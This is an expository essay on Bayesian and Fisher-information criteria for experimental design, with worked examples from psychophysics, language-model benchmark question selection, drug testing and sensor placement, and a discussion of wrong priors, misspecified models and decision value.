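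Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated tests of 60 to 120 trials, using depth perception as their model. They compared Psi and several variants with the method of constant stimuli, which fixes the stimuli in advance. The best results came from psi-marginal, which ignores information about parameters the experimenter doesn't care about, and from a version of it with an adaptive grid. Judged by the spread of their estimates, these two were 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli and 1.6 times as precise as Psi with 120 trials. With 60 trials, they did about as well as Psi with 120.

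None of this helped when the assumed curve had the wrong shape. Depth perception fails when the difference between the two eyes' images is too small or too large, so performance can rise and then fall as the difference grows. Methods that assumed performance only rises had median biases above 4,000%, even after 120 trials, while those that allowed for the fall kept the bias below 5%.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated observers. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* found fewer than ten published studies that reported QUEST+ results from real people, and only one that compared it with another method. In that study, QUEST+ agreed well with a staircase, was quick, and gave more repeatable results.

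Some hearing researchers combine the two measures. *Multi-dimensional evaluation of user-operated audible contrast sensitivity tests* adapts a procedure by Remus and Collins that updates a posterior after each response but uses the Fisher information matrix to pick the next sound level. In *A comparison of adaptive psychometric procedures* (2007), Remus and Collins concluded that sophisticated procedures of both kinds can speed up measurement. Chopin and colleagues' results favour mutual information over fixed stimuli, but they did not test a Fisher-based rule.

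### Choosing benchmark questions for language models

Developers test language models on benchmarks with thousands of questions, often many times during training, which becomes expensive. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) treated the models as examinees. They fitted the two-parameter logistic model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then tested saved copies of six other models from different stages of training, choosing each question by the standard rule of maximum Fisher information at the current ability estimate.

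The experiment also included two versions that chose questions at random, to separate the effect of choosing questions from that of estimating ability. One scored models by the share of correct answers, and the other by estimated ability. In the table, rank error is the average distance between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank on a different benchmark for the same skill. Fluctuation measures how much the score moves up and down from one stage of training to the next. Lower values are better for both.

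| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Maximum Fisher information, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, choosing them well barely improves the ranking, but it still more than halves the fluctuation. Random selection includes many questions that are far too easy or too hard for the model at that stage, and these add little precision. The best questions range from very easy at the start of training to very hard at the end.

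The factor $a^2$ also helps the Fisher rule avoid mislabelled questions, because strong models tend to get them "wrong", which lowers their estimated discrimination. In sets of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average and the Fisher rule 0.01. The rule works less well for models stronger than any of the 102. Questions that none of those models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't grade a new model that reaches them until someone refits the item parameters.

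Hofmann and colleagues mainly compare their method with random selection and five earlier methods, not with mutual information. The simulations of human tests suggest that switching to mutual information would help mainly in very short evaluations. When Hofmann and colleagues let the test stop at a set precision, it needed from about 20 to more than 80 questions, and by that length the rules had mostly converged in the simulations of human tests. With ten questions, mutual information might still do better, particularly if the program starts with no information about how capable the model is.

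*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same Fisher rule to safety benchmarks and describes it as maximising information gain and reducing posterior uncertainty. That description is fair once the ability estimate is good, but it can be wrong before then, as the steep and shallow questions show.

The choice of rule matters more when a single test measures several abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) notes that picking the question with the largest trace of the Fisher information matrix then no longer minimises the variance of the estimates, and instead uses optimal-design criteria based on the inverse of the accumulated information. Suppose a model's mathematical ability is already well known, with a posterior variance of 0.05, while its legal ability has a variance of 1. A mathematics question with $a=2$ and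 a law question with $a=1$ both match the model's level. The trace is 1 for the mathematics question and 0.25 for the law question, so the trace rule selects the mathematics question. Mutual information selects the law question, which under the normal approximation would provide 0.112 nats, compared with 0.024 for the mathematics question.

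## What if the prior or the model is wrong, or only some parameters matter?

Mutual information is computed from a prior and a likelihood, and Fisher information from a likelihood and a parameter value. Any of these inputs can be wrong. Even when they are right, both measures can give a high score to a measurement that is informative only about parameters the investigator doesn't need.

### A confident prior that is wrong

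The carpenter had little reason to measure the steel rod, because the prior standard deviation was only 0.1 mm and the ruler's error was 0.5 mm. But suppose someone set the machine wrongly and the rod is 2 mm too long, which is 20 prior standard deviations from the expected length. Mutual information is still 0.020 nats, because it depends on the prior and the noise, not on the true length. Fisher information is 4 per mm² regardless of the prior. A carpenter who relied on Fisher information would measure the rod and get a reading about four noise standard deviations from the expected one.

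Taking the reading isn't enough, though. Under the stated prior, Bayes' rule moves the estimate only 4% of the way towards the reading, or about 0.08 mm. To correct the error, the carpenter has to doubt the prior, and it is best to put that doubt into the prior from the start. Suppose the carpenter allows a 5% chance that the setting was wrong, in which case the length has a standard deviation of 2 mm:

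| | Stated prior | Prior with a 5% chance of a wrong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| Change in the estimate after a reading 2 mm too long (mm) | 0.08 | 1.8 |

The same reading now raises the probability of a wrong setting from 5% to 95%. If the carpenter could measure only one piece, the plank would still be the better choice, since it gives 0.805 nats, but the information from the rod is no longer negligible.

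Fisher information can also mislead when it depends on the parameter. Suppose the amount of a substance decays as $e^{-\theta t}$ and a reading at time $t$ has normal noise with variance $s$. The reading's Fisher information about the decay rate $\theta$ is $t^2e^{-2\theta t}/s$, which is highest at $t=1/\theta$. An investigator who guesses a rate of 1 per hour and maximises Fisher information will take the reading after an hour. If the rate is really 5 per hour, almost nothing is left by then, and a reading after 12 minutes would have had 119 times as much Fisher information. Someone who thought rates of 1 and 5 equally likely, and maximised mutual information, would take the reading after about 24 minutes, when the two predictions differ most. At either rate, that reading has just over half of the highest possible Fisher information. A prior that reflects the uncertainty therefore protects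 against a bad guess, but a narrow prior around the wrong rate would not.

### Wrong priors in adaptive experiments

In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell tested how much a mistaken prior harms experiments that choose each question by mutual information. They simulated 1,000 ability tests per condition, each with 31 questions. In some conditions, the prior's mean was two units too high or too low. They compared the adaptive tests with a fixed test that asked one question at each of 31 evenly spaced difficulties.

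The adaptive tests did better under every prior. Even with a wrong prior, they ended with more probability on the true ability than the fixed test did with the right one. Tests with wide priors recovered from mistakes faster than tests with narrow ones. In a simulation of how quickly people forget, the adaptive design again beat the fixed one whenever both used the same prior, but the prior mattered more. A fixed design with the right prior generally did better than an adaptive design whose prior assumed slow forgetting for people who forgot quickly.

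The simulations also show that data can change beliefs a lot without teaching much. When the examinees were weaker than the prior implied, their answers moved the posterior further than expected, but the estimates did not approach the true abilities any sooner. Much of the surprise came from guessing. Similarly, under the stated prior, a reading of the overlong rod produces an average divergence of 0.31 nats between posterior and prior, 16 times the expected amount, yet leaves the estimate about 1.9 mm off.

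Wrong priors did more damage when the aim was to find out which of two models was right. A model with unknown parameters makes definite predictions only once those parameters have a prior, so a bad prior can make the true model look wrong. Suppose responses scatter with a standard deviation of 10 under one model and 11 under another. If everyone follows the first model, but people differ from each other more than its prior allows, most people's responses can fit the second model better. Choosing questions by mutual information makes this worse because it favours questions for which the two models' predictions, with their given priors, differ most, and so it can quickly produce strong evidence for the wrong model. More data would eventually correct the mistake, but experiments on people are often short.

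### Designing for the worst case

Go and Isaac, whose two blood tests showed how a slightly wrong prior can change the ranking of experiments, proposed scoring each experiment by its mutual information under the least favourable prior nearby. "Nearby" means within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the stated prior. They approximate mutual information by a linear function of the prior, which reduces the search over priors to a search over one number $\lambda$:

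$$I_\varepsilon=\max_{\lambda>0}\Big[-\lambda\varepsilon-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_\theta\exp(-D_\theta/\lambda)\Big].$$

$D_\theta$ is the divergence of the data distribution at $\theta$ from the overall prediction. Mutual information is the plain average of $D_\theta$, whereas this formula gives more weight to parameter values about which the experiment would reveal little. In a test on a model of people's preferences, with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the robust score reduced the value of some experiments much more than others and changed which one ranked best. Go and Isaac did not test whether the new choice led to better estimates, and they left open how to choose $\varepsilon$.

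This method guards against expecting too much from an experiment, but it does not help when the prior is too confident. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the score for measuring the rod falls from 0.020 to 0.007 nats, because the least favourable prior is even narrower than the stated one. No prior that close to the stated one gives more than about 0.042 nats. The true length is far outside the region the method considers.

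Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, let an adversary distort the prior and the likelihood together, within a limited divergence. The best response to the adversary has two parts. The investigator updates beliefs more cautiously, using

$$p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^\alpha$$

in place of prior times likelihood, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the investigator trusts the model less. The design maximises a generalisation of mutual information due to Robin Sibson. For $\alpha$ close to 1, it is approximately

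$$I(\theta;y)-\frac{1-\alpha}2\operatorname{Var}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid y)}{p(\theta)}\right],$$

so it penalises designs whose information varies a lot from one outcome to another.

The method had two tests, each with 10,000 simulated experiments. One was a straight-line regression in which the noise had more extreme values than the model assumed. The other divided subjects between two versions of a product and estimated each version's success rate, with counts that varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the root mean squared error of the posterior mean:

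| $\alpha$ | Regression, random design | Regression, best design | Two versions, random design | Two versions, best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

In the regression, choosing the design by ordinary mutual information removed more than 60% of the error, and using the robust criterion removed only another 4%. In the comparison of two versions, the robust criterion cut the error by a third. Ordinary posteriors were overconfident in both tests, and lowering $\alpha$ reduced the overconfidence. But the robust criterion can choose odd designs. When the comparison had 100 subjects and $\alpha$ was at or below 0.147, it assigned all of them to one group and relied on the prior for the other. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a subjective choice, like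 the prior.

Updating more cautiously to protect against a wrong likelihood also makes a wrong prior harder to correct. With $\alpha=0.1$, the reading of the overlong rod would move the carpenter's estimate by 0.008 mm instead of 0.08 mm.

### When the model is wrong

Both measures take the likelihood as given, so neither the width of the prior nor the choice of parameter value will reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose an investigator assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4. The assumed Fisher information of each reading is 1, so the investigator expects an estimate from $n$ readings to have variance $1/n$, but the true variance is $4/n$. With a prior variance of 1, the investigator also calculates the mutual information of one reading as 0.35 nats, when the correct value is 0.11.

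One problem for Fisher information is that its two definitions no longer agree when the model is wrong. Write $A$ for the expected curvature of the log-likelihood and $B$ for the variance of the score, both averaged over the data that really arise. These are equal if the model is right. If it is wrong, a maximum likelihood estimate from a large number $n$ of readings has a variance of about $A^{-1}BA^{-1}/n$. In the example, $A=1$ and $B=4$. An investigator can estimate both from data already collected, but estimating them before the experiment requires some idea of how the model might fail.

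A wrong model also affects which data the investigator collects. Suppose the true relationship is $1+2x-\tfrac12x^2$, and the investigator fits a straight line between $x=0$ and $x=4$. With a wide prior, both mutual information and D-optimality put half the measurements at each end. The true height is 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at 1, while the true curve rises to 3 in the middle. The mean squared error across the range is 2.13, apart from noise. With evenly spread measurements, the best line would be flat at 2.33 and the error would be 0.36, a sixth as large. Because a straight line can match the true heights at both ends exactly, taking more measurements there would not reveal the mistake.

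Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, fitted a straight line to data from the same curve. They multiplied mutual information by a factor that favours measurements similar to the cases the model will later have to predict. This gave better predictions than mutual information alone or random selection.

Resembling the later cases is only part of the answer, because a wrong model has two sources of error. Let $f^\star$ be the true curve, $\bar f$ the best curve the model can produce, and $\hat f$ the fitted one. The mean squared error of prediction is

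$$\mathbb{E}(\bar f-f^\star)^2+\mathbb{E}(\hat f-\bar f)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}(\bar f-f^\star)(\hat f-\bar f),$$

averaged over the later cases. The last term is negative if the errors from limited data tend to offset the errors from the wrong model. Tang and colleagues added a factor to encourage this, and the resulting rule predicted best on the curve, in a search for sound sources, and in a drug study. In the last two, its measurements resembled the later cases *least* of all the methods compared. The rule can't observe the true errors, so it looks for places where the current fit disagrees with a second fitted curve. Disagreement doesn't show which curve is nearer the truth, so the experiments are better evidence for the rule than the theory is.

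*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) deals with corrupted readings by replacing the likelihood with a loss function that gives less weight to surprising readings. The method uses this loss both to choose measurements and to update beliefs. In one experiment, the task was to locate two hidden objects from the strength of their signals. An adaptive design based on mutual information clustered its measurements around both objects when the readings were sound, but failed to find both when some were corrupt. The new design found both despite the corrupt readings. Across the paper's experiments, it did about as well as the ordinary method when the model was right and usually better when it was wrong.

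In one version, a reading $k$ predictive standard deviations from its expected value has weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, and the loss function squares this weight. The reading of the overlong rod would then count about 6% as much as an unsurprising one. A surprising reading may mean that the ruler slipped or that the prior is wrong, and using this rule amounts to assuming that the ruler slipped. An investigator who suspects both should keep the reading and repeat the measurement.

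### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Machine learning researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. Collecting more data can leave this uncertainty unchanged, although researchers usually expect more data to remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observations at one setting are fair coin flips independent of the bit, and an observation at a second setting reveals the bit exactly. If all the training data come from the first setting, the mutual information between the bit and an observation at the second setting stays at $\log2$, or 0.69 nats, however many data are collected. One observation at the second setting reduces it to zero.

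If one training example in a thousand comes from the revealing setting, a thousand examples still leave 37% of the uncertainty on average. Mutual information works well here as a rule for choosing the next observation, since it is 0.69 nats for the revealing setting and zero for the coin flips. But a high value does not justify collecting more of the same kind of data one already has.

A model's estimate of what it will learn also depends on its own simulated data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) tested such estimates in simple models where everything could be calculated exactly. With few observations, mutual information was a poor estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of the model's predictions. It was closer to the true average information that one more observation gives about the parameters. This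 may explain why BALD, which scores examples by mutual information, does well at choosing training data, where only the next few labels matter. The errors shrank as data accumulated, but these models could represent the true source of the data, and the errors aren't guaranteed to shrink in a model that can't.

Engineers who estimate mutual information from disagreement among neural networks can get values that are too low. Young proves that, under some kinds of training, the disagreement falls to zero while the true mutual information stays positive. In an experiment, the disagreement fell by a factor of about a thousand while the true mutual information did not change.

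### Parameters of interest and nuisance parameters

Even a correct model with an accurate prior may contain nuisance parameters, which affect the data but the investigator doesn't want to learn about. Suppose a doctor can take one reading with noise variance 1. It can measure either a patient's sensitivity to a drug, which has prior variance 1, or a trait irrelevant to the treatment, which has prior variance 9.

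| Measurement | Fisher information about the parameter measured | Mutual information with all parameters (nats) | Mutual information with drug sensitivity (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated trait | 1 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Drug sensitivity | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Mutual information with all the parameters favours the unrelated trait because the doctor knows less about it. Fisher information rates the two equally. The remedy for mutual information is to calculate it for the parameters of interest alone, as psi-marginal does in tests of eyesight. If $\psi$ stands for these and $\nu$ for the nuisance parameters, the chain rule gives

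$$I(\psi;y)=I(\psi,\nu;y)-I(\nu;y\mid\psi).$$

For Fisher information, the investigator divides the matrix into blocks and removes whatever the data can't separate from the nuisance parameters:

$$F_{\psi\cdot\nu}=F_{\psi\psi}-F_{\psi\nu}F_{\nu\nu}^{-1}F_{\nu\psi}.$$

The subtracted term is the covariance of the part of the score for $\psi$ that a linear function of the score for $\nu$ can predict. The inverse of $F_{\psi\cdot\nu}$ is the Cramér–Rao bound for $\psi$ when $\nu$ is also unknown.

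If the scale with an unknown zero error has noise variance 1, every entry of the matrix is 1 after one reading of a parcel. The formula then gives $1-1=0$, because the reading could be high either because the parcel is heavy or because the scale reads high. A second reading with the pan empty adds 1 to the entry for the zero error, and the formula gives $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. This is right, because the difference between the two readings estimates the weight with variance 2.

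Mutual information also depends on what the investigator already knows about the zero error. Suppose the zero error has prior variance 4 and the parcel's weight has prior variance 9. The zero error acts as extra noise, and the parcel reading alone provides 0.51 nats about the weight. Adding the empty-pan reading raises the total to 0.90 nats. One can include the same knowledge in the Fisher formula by adding the prior precision of the nuisance parameter, here ¼, to $F_{\nu\nu}$.

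Removing nuisance parameters from mutual information requires averaging the likelihood over them, which adds an integral and makes the result depend on their prior. When choosing between models, each model's own parameters are nuisance parameters, and this dependence on their prior is why mistaken priors did so much harm in the simulations in *Knowing what to know*. The Fisher formula without the added precision needs no prior for the nuisance parameters, though it may still need a guess at their values.

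### Information about predictions

Investigators often want good predictions and don't care about the parameters themselves. The natural target is then the expected predictive information gain, which is the mutual information between the observation and a future outcome, averaged over the cases that need predictions. BAIT's objective is a counterpart based on Fisher information.

The best design can depend on which parameters matter. For the straight line with prior variance 100 and four measurements, splitting the measurements between the two ends gives 5.31 nats about the intercept and slope together, while taking all four at $x=0$ gives 3.00. But if only the intercept matters, measuring at $x=0$ is better, because it gives 3.00 nats about the intercept and the split design gives 2.65. Fisher information about the intercept, with the slope removed, is also higher when all four measurements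 are at $x=0$ (4, compared with 2 for the split design).

Young gives a related formula. Let $J$ be the hidden quantity, $Z$ a new observation and $Y$ the outcome to predict. The observation reduces the mutual information between $J$ and $Y$ by an average of

$$I(J;Z)-I(J;Z\mid Y),$$

which is its information about $J$ minus the part that would remain useful even if one knew $Y$. If $Z$ and $Y$ are independent once $J$ is known, this difference is simply $I(Y;Z)$, the predictive information gain.

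Otherwise it can be negative, and Young concludes that some data "strictly hurts". That conclusion is too strong. Suppose $J$ and $Y$ are independent random bits, and $Z$ indicates whether they differ. Before we observe $Z$, knowing $J$ would not help to predict $Y$. Afterwards it would determine $Y$ exactly, so the mutual information between them rises from zero to 0.69 nats. But $Y$ is as uncertain as before, and only the amount of that uncertainty we could remove by learning $J$ has changed. On average, new data can never increase the total uncertainty about $Y$.

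### More nats can be worth less

When the investigator has to make a decision, the most direct measure of an experiment is how much it should improve that decision. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised this measure, the expected value of sample information, in the 1960s. If action $a$ has utility $U(a,\theta)$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}\big(U(a,\theta)\mid y\big)\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}\,U(a,\theta).$$

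The first term is the expected utility of the best action after seeing the data, and the second is the expected utility of the best action without them.

Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely strains of an infection. A drug benefits patients with seven of the strains by 1 unit but harms those with the eighth by 20. Not treating has utility 0. Without a test, treating has an expected utility of −1.625, so the doctor doesn't treat. One test sorts the strains into four pairs and reports which pair includes the patient's strain. Another reports only whether the patient has the dangerous strain.

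| | Test that reports the pair | Test for the dangerous strain |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the strain (nats) | 1.39 | 0.38 |
| Mutual information with whether the drug is harmful (nats) | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Expected value of sample information | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The test that reports the pair gives more than three times as much information about the strain but is worth less. It lets the doctor treat patients in the three safe pairs, but a patient with the harmless strain in the remaining pair goes untreated. Much of its information distinguishes between strains that call for the same treatment.

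Restricting mutual information to whether the drug is harmful gives the right ranking here, but it still does not account for the stakes. If the dangerous strain caused only half a unit of harm, the doctor would treat the patient whichever pair the test reported. The test would then be useless for this decision, although both its full and restricted mutual information would stay the same.

Bickford Smith and colleagues use the same reasoning to define uncertainty itself. The uncertainty of a belief is the expected loss of the best action under it, so it depends on the decision. Under the logarithmic score that Bernardo used to justify mutual information, the uncertainty is entropy. If the action is to report a single number and the loss is squared error, the uncertainty is variance. In the linear model with normal noise and prior covariance $\Sigma$, the expected reduction in a weighted sum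 of squared errors is

$$\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma)-\operatorname{tr}\big(W(\Sigma^{-1}+F)^{-1}\big),$$

where the matrix $W$ states how much each error matters. Maximising this is A-optimality with weights and a prior, so Fisher information can serve a decision too, provided the investigator supplies the weights. The difficulty with the expected value of sample information is that many experiments have no single decision in view, and different users of the results may face different ones.

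### Taking account of the size of errors

Mutual information does not depend on the units or scale of the parameters, so it can't reflect how large an error is. If a posterior has two equal, narrow peaks, not knowing which is right adds 0.69 nats of uncertainty whether the peaks are a millimetre or a kilometre apart.

Kerrigan, Naesseth and Rainforth (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design*, propose a measure that does depend on distance. They start, as mutual information does, by comparing the true joint distribution of parameters and data with the one that would hold if the two were independent. But they compare them by the least average cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other:

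$$T=\min_\gamma\mathbb{E}_\gamma\,c(\theta,y,\theta',y').$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan for matching each pair $(\theta,y)$ from the joint distribution with a pair $(\theta',y')$ from the independent one, and the investigator chooses the cost $c$. The result is called mutual transport dependence. By default, $c$ is the squared distance between the parameters plus the squared distance between the data.

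In one example, a sensor must locate a source on a line, and the source is most likely to be at zero. Mutual information is highest with the sensor at zero. If the source is at −1, the reading then gives the source's distance but not its side, so the posterior has two peaks. Under the transport measure, the best sensor position is about 1.3 units to one side of zero, where the reading can often distinguish the two possible source positions.

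Kerrigan and colleagues also simulated ten-question studies of how people value baskets of goods. A parameter $\rho$ describes how readily a person substitutes one good for another. The average error in $\rho$ was 0.018 with the transport measure and 0.047 with a contrastive bound on mutual information. Economists usually want the elasticity, $1/(1-\rho)$, which changes very fast when $\rho$ is near 1. The average error in elasticity was 1.8 with the transport measure and 24.9 with the contrastive bound. Defining the transport cost in terms of elasticity and other transformed parameters reduced the transport measure's elasticity error to 0.5. The comparison may understate how well mutual information performs, because the search with the contrastive bound occasionally produced very poor designs.

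Being able to choose the cost function helps when some errors matter more than others. In a search for two sources, Kerrigan and colleagues weighted errors more heavily whenever a source lay in a critical region. With the resulting design, they established much sooner whether the region contained a source, and located the sources about as accurately as with the unweighted version. Calculating the measure requires only simulated data, and optimising one design took about 30 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for the contrastive bound.

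The ranking of experiments now depends on units, as it does with the trace of Fisher information. The default cost function depends even on the units of the data, which are rarely relevant to the investigator's aims. For a parameter with a normal prior of variance $v$, a version that counts only squared distances between parameter values can't exceed $2v$ times the mutual information. A design that scores well on this version must therefore also provide a fair amount of mutual information. But a design can provide many nats and still score poorly if they are about digits of the parameter too small to matter.
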